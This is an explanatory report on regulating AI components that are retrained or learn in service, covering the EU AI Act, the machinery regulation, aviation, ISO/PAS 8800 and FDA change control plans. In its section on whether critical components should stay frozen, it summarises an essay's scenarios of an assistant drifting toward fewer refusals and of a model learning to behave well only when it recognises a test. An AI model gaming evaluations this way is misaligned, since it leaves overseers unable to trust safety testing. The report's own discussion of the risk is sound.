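Engineers may still need permission to install a retrained component after showing that it works. The client or a classification society usually gives that permission for a weld network or a surrogate model, because these are tools for making a product rather than parts of it. The law matters more when the component is part of a machine, vehicle, aircraft or gas supply.

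Legal regimes differ on whether a component may learn in service and on which changes need fresh approval.

| Regime | May it learn in service? | What needs fresh approval? | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, within limits fixed at the first assessment | A "substantial modification" | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU machinery regulation | Yes, unless the learning could create a hazard | Unplanned changes that add risk and call for new protection | Starts in January 2027 |
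| US aviation | Still a research topic | Every new version | A roadmap, not a binding rule |
| US medical devices | Yes, if an approved plan covers it | Changes outside the plan | In use |

In the EU, approval usually means a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Independent bodies carry out some of these assessments, and manufacturers do others themselves.

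### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, concern high-risk systems. In engineering, these are mainly safety components of regulated products and of critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this group when it amended the Act in July 2026. Systems used only for efficiency, automation or non-safety quality control no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A component that shuts down a gas supplier's tank would count, but the surrogate model for brackets almost certainly would not.

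The omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 43(4), the Act's central rule on updates, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, even if the current user continues to use it (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*). The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act's preamble gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance (European Commission, *Recital 128*).

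Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider (the company responsible for the system) determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The preamble adds that the first assessment must have covered them.

This is easy to apply when only one number can change. Suppose a component lowers the trip level of a gas tank as the pressure sensor ages. The provider could declare that the level will stay between 8.5 and 8.8 bar and test the shutdown across that range. A move to 8.6 bar would need no new assessment, but a move to 8.9 bar probably would.

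Specifying the changes in advance is much harder for a network with thousands of weights. A provider might promise that accuracy will stay above 95%, but that limits the result without describing the changes, and it is unclear from the Act whether such a promise is enough. A proven region for the weights, of the kind Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate for small networks, would come closer to describing the changes.

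Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any feedback loops that remain. The bearing monitor, whose warnings distort the maintenance records, illustrates this risk. But the duty covers systems that continue to learn after sale, so a plant that retrains a frozen model once a year on its own maintenance records can create the same loop without clearly falling under it.

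Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, throughout its life. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of the first group of high-risk systems three months to use it.

Older systems get different treatment. If a provider sold at least one unit before the relevant date, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

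The exemption gives providers a reason not to retrain an old model that has slowly become less accurate, because retraining might make the full set of duties apply. The omnibus does not specify whether retraining with the same network structure counts as a change of design.

### Which updates are substantial?

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through several unclear cases for CERRE, a research centre on regulation. (Companies including Apple and Microsoft contributed support or comments to the project.) His main example is software that ranks job applicants, but the same cases occur in engineering:

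- The owner keeps the system unchanged but uses it on a wider group of cases.
- The owner retrains it on recent data of the same kind, and performance shifts slightly between groups.
- The owner changes the scoring weights and the cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model behind the system, and accuracy changes significantly.

In the third case, the risk level may change even though the code and training data stay the same, and in the first case the settings stay the same too. Schnurr treats all four cases as open questions, and the answers depend heavily on what the initial assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to define that assessment broadly, so that fewer later changes fall outside it.

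An update can also qualify for the exemption and still cause harm elsewhere. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system now receives scores outside the range it was tested on, so it may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it.

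The same thing could happen in a yard where a program orders an ultrasound test whenever the weld network gives a crack probability above 30%. Suppose the old network gave welds with one kind of faint line a probability of 35%, although only 25% of them were cracked. A retrained network gives the more accurate figure of 25%, so the program no longer orders ultrasound for any of these welds, even though a quarter of them are cracked. The yard should therefore test the network and the ordering program together after any update.

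A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system may become its provider and take on the provider's duties. When a high-risk system depends on another company's model, the amended Act requires the system's provider and the model's supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This gives a tool vendor some legal support when it asks a model supplier for notice of changes, though the Act does not set a notice period.

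In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until the guidelines settle the unclear cases, a provider's safest course is to write down the changes it expects, including changes of threshold and supplier, before the first assessment.

### Machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and, according to the compliance website cegate, applies in full from 20 January 2027. The omnibus places AI in machinery mainly under this regulation instead of the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, describes the regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

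The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover the AI Act's technical requirements, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 43(4) of the Act is not included, so its exemption for planned learning does not carry over automatically.

The machinery regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification. A change to a machine already on the market or in use counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

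1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The third condition fits mechanical changes better than retraining. For example, a robot arm might stop when its camera detects a person, and an unplanned update might raise the share of people it misses from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The update was a substantial modification if the remedy is a light barrier connected to the safety controls, but on a literal reading it was not if the remedy is to reinstall the old version, because nobody has to add a guard. Other safety duties would still apply, but this definition is a poor test of whether a learning component needs fresh approval.

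Annex III of the regulation deals with learning more directly. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules, including during a learning phase, in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. A robot could therefore learn a faster route between two shelves, but not to keep a shorter distance from people if that created a danger.

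The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery product that an independent body must assess. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

In ordinary English, "self-evolving" suggests something that keeps changing itself. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, also applies the term to components that stopped learning before sale, arguing that their behaviour evolved during training. On this reading, most safety components based on machine learning would need an independent assessment, even if they were frozen. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a financial interest in the broader reading.

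The consultancy IBF Solutions expects the Commission to publish its guide to the regulation in the last quarter of 2026. Only draft chapters are available so far. A manufacturer planning to launch a frozen safety component in early 2027 would be wise to contact an independent body now, since there may be little time to arrange an assessment after the guide appears.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

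In US aviation, the FAA's roadmap calls for separate safety assurance for each version of a learned component. It leaves components that continue to learn while in service as a topic for research.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has also written its guidance mainly for models that are frozen at approval. In November 2025 it opened a consultation (NPA 2025-07) on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements do not include Article 43(4) either, so aviation will continue to use its own process for approving design changes.

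Carmakers can follow ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a component that detects road signs. The specification requires developers to identify what will keep the system safe in operation and to design the system so that it can limit the harm from weaknesses discovered after release.

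In the example, the component must detect stop signs in 95% of camera frames where one is within 80 metres, and estimate each sign's position to within 1.2 metres. Hawkins derives such limits from the number of missed stop signs that the vehicle's safety analysis allows per 1,000 miles.

His example ends with verification before release. If a manufacturer used only these limits to approve an update, it could replace a version that detects signs in 99% of frames with one that detects them in 96%. The new version would pass, although it misses signs in four times as many frames. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a version could also pass while missing one sign in twenty completely, perhaps because those signs are faded or partly hidden by trees. The manufacturer would also need to compare the two versions sign by sign.

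### The US change plan for medical devices

Medicine has the most developed model for approving changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or authorised more than 1,400 devices with AI since 1995. Under its guidance of August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

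The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists what the manufacturer intends to change. The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks. A change outside the description may need a new submission, and such a plan cannot cover a new intended use. A retrained model that fails the agreed tests cannot go into service under the plan.

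Afdideh and colleagues designed AEGIS partly to put such plans into practice. It gives each candidate one of four verdicts: approval, approval with extra monitoring, review by clinicians, or rejection. A candidate must pass every check for full approval and is rejected if it fails any safety check. One check compares the candidate with a fixed reference to guard against bio-creep.

In the sepsis test, eight of the eleven candidates received full approval, and the other three verdicts went to one candidate each. The rejected candidate detected 42.8% of sepsis cases, far below the 65% minimum, so it was an easier test than a borderline candidate would have been.

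Afdideh and colleagues also point out that the US and EU rules leave manufacturers to decide which measurements should trigger an update or a return to the old version, how much performance loss to accept, how to detect drift statistically, and what records to keep. A plan can therefore look complete but contain weak limits that a reviewer may miss.

A yard could write a similar plan for its weld network.

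| Part of the plan | What the yard might write |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the same network twice a year on new radiographs, with the same detector, steels and range of thickness |
| Tests | Compare each candidate with the originally approved version on sealed images of cracked welds, and reject it if it could be more than 2 points worse |
| Effects and risks | List what a missed crack can cause, who might still catch it, and how to return to the old version |
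| Outside the plan | A new detector, thicker plate, a different porosity limit, or a decision to stop examining every image |

The format suits engineering because people must agree on the tests before they have a candidate they want to install. For updates meant to change only certain answers, the yard could add a change envelope.

But the owner must still collect the evidence that a change plan's tests need. The yard's invented candidate was tested on only 200 cracked welds and could have been up to 6 points worse than the incumbent, so it would fail the test in the table. The tank's shutdown would still need thousands of failure-free tests after each retraining. Change plans are therefore most useful for components of low or moderate criticality, where the owner can collect enough labelled cases for every update.

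A yard may also have no one to approve the plan. Medical manufacturers can submit one plan to the FDA for the whole US market, but a yard may have twenty clients, each with its own contract. A classification society could review the plan once for all of them, if the clients agreed to accept its decision.

### Should critical components stay frozen?

Some engineers would freeze any component in a critical role. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, acknowledges that continuous learning helps a system adapt to new surroundings and respond to operator feedback. But it warns that learning in service may make the system's behaviour unsafe and makes assurance harder. The report therefore assumes, unless it states otherwise, that systems finish learning before deployment.

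The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) notes that developers currently train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, so users get the same model that the evaluators tested. It argues that if the model keeps learning from its users, its weights after six months differ from those evaluated, and the original report no longer describes the model in use.

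The essay imagines a programming assistant that refuses dangerous requests. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason. If the assistant learns from what satisfies its users, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. Similarly, a weld-inspection network that kept learning from hurried inspectors' corrections could start to pass faint cracks.

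Continuous testing does not fully solve the problem, because a model that also learns from the tests may learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. The essay suggests limits on how far a model may move from its tested state, logs of what it has learned, a separation between fixed and changeable parts, and continuous certification, but says none of these is fully developed.

The essay argues from invented scenarios rather than experiments, and it covers only part of the problem. It treats the evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update, but drift can raise the model's error rate even if its weights stay the same. The essay also claims that current frameworks, including the AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. Article 43(4) of the Act already provides for systems that keep learning, though it leaves providers to work out how to predict what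 such a system will learn.

The National Academies describe the opposite danger, that a system in open surroundings, such as public roads, will meet objects that did not exist during its training. It has to detect that they are new, and it will sometimes fail to. The National Academies therefore consider continuous improvement a requirement for such systems. If a new kind of vehicle appears, for example, developers need to collect training and test data for it, retrain the system, and adjust how it responds.

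All of this can happen offline, so the two positions are closer than they seem. A carmaker can freeze each version while it is on the road and release a better one every few months. The disagreement is about how often to replace a frozen component. The right frequency depends on how fast conditions change and how reliably the acceptance test catches a bad update.

To compare these two factors, suppose changing conditions add a fixed amount to a component's error rate every year. Yearly retraining removes this drift, but one update in ten introduces an undetected loss of 4 percentage points that lasts until the next update. These losses add an average of 0.4 points to the error rate.

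| Drift per year | Average extra error, frozen for ten years | Average extra error, retrained every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 0.10 points | 0.41 points |
| 0.09 points | 0.45 points | 0.45 points |
| 0.50 points | 2.50 points | 0.65 points |

Freezing a component works better than retraining it when drift is below about 0.09 points a year. A component that monitors pressure in a sealed tank might stay below that level for years, as long as the sensor works properly, but a camera on a public road probably would not. Better acceptance tests would favour retraining even when drift is slow.

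Average performance matters less for a protective function. If a shutdown may fail on only 0.05% of demands, an undetected loss of 4 percentage points is 80 times that limit. The case for freezing such a component is strong, but only if its owner keeps checking that operating conditions still match those it was approved for, and withdraws it when they don't.

The law is weaker on checking components that haven't been updated than on checking updates. A new version can require a new assessment, but a new contractor or an ageing sensor usually does not, so any resulting problem has to be found through required monitoring. Medical experience suggests that incident reports are not enough. Babic and colleagues, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, reviewed 943 adverse events involving AI devices in the FDA's database. They found the reporting system insufficient for assessing whether such devices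 are safe and effective, partly because drift does not count as an adverse event. A component that is never updated could therefore get worse for years without anyone having to file a report.
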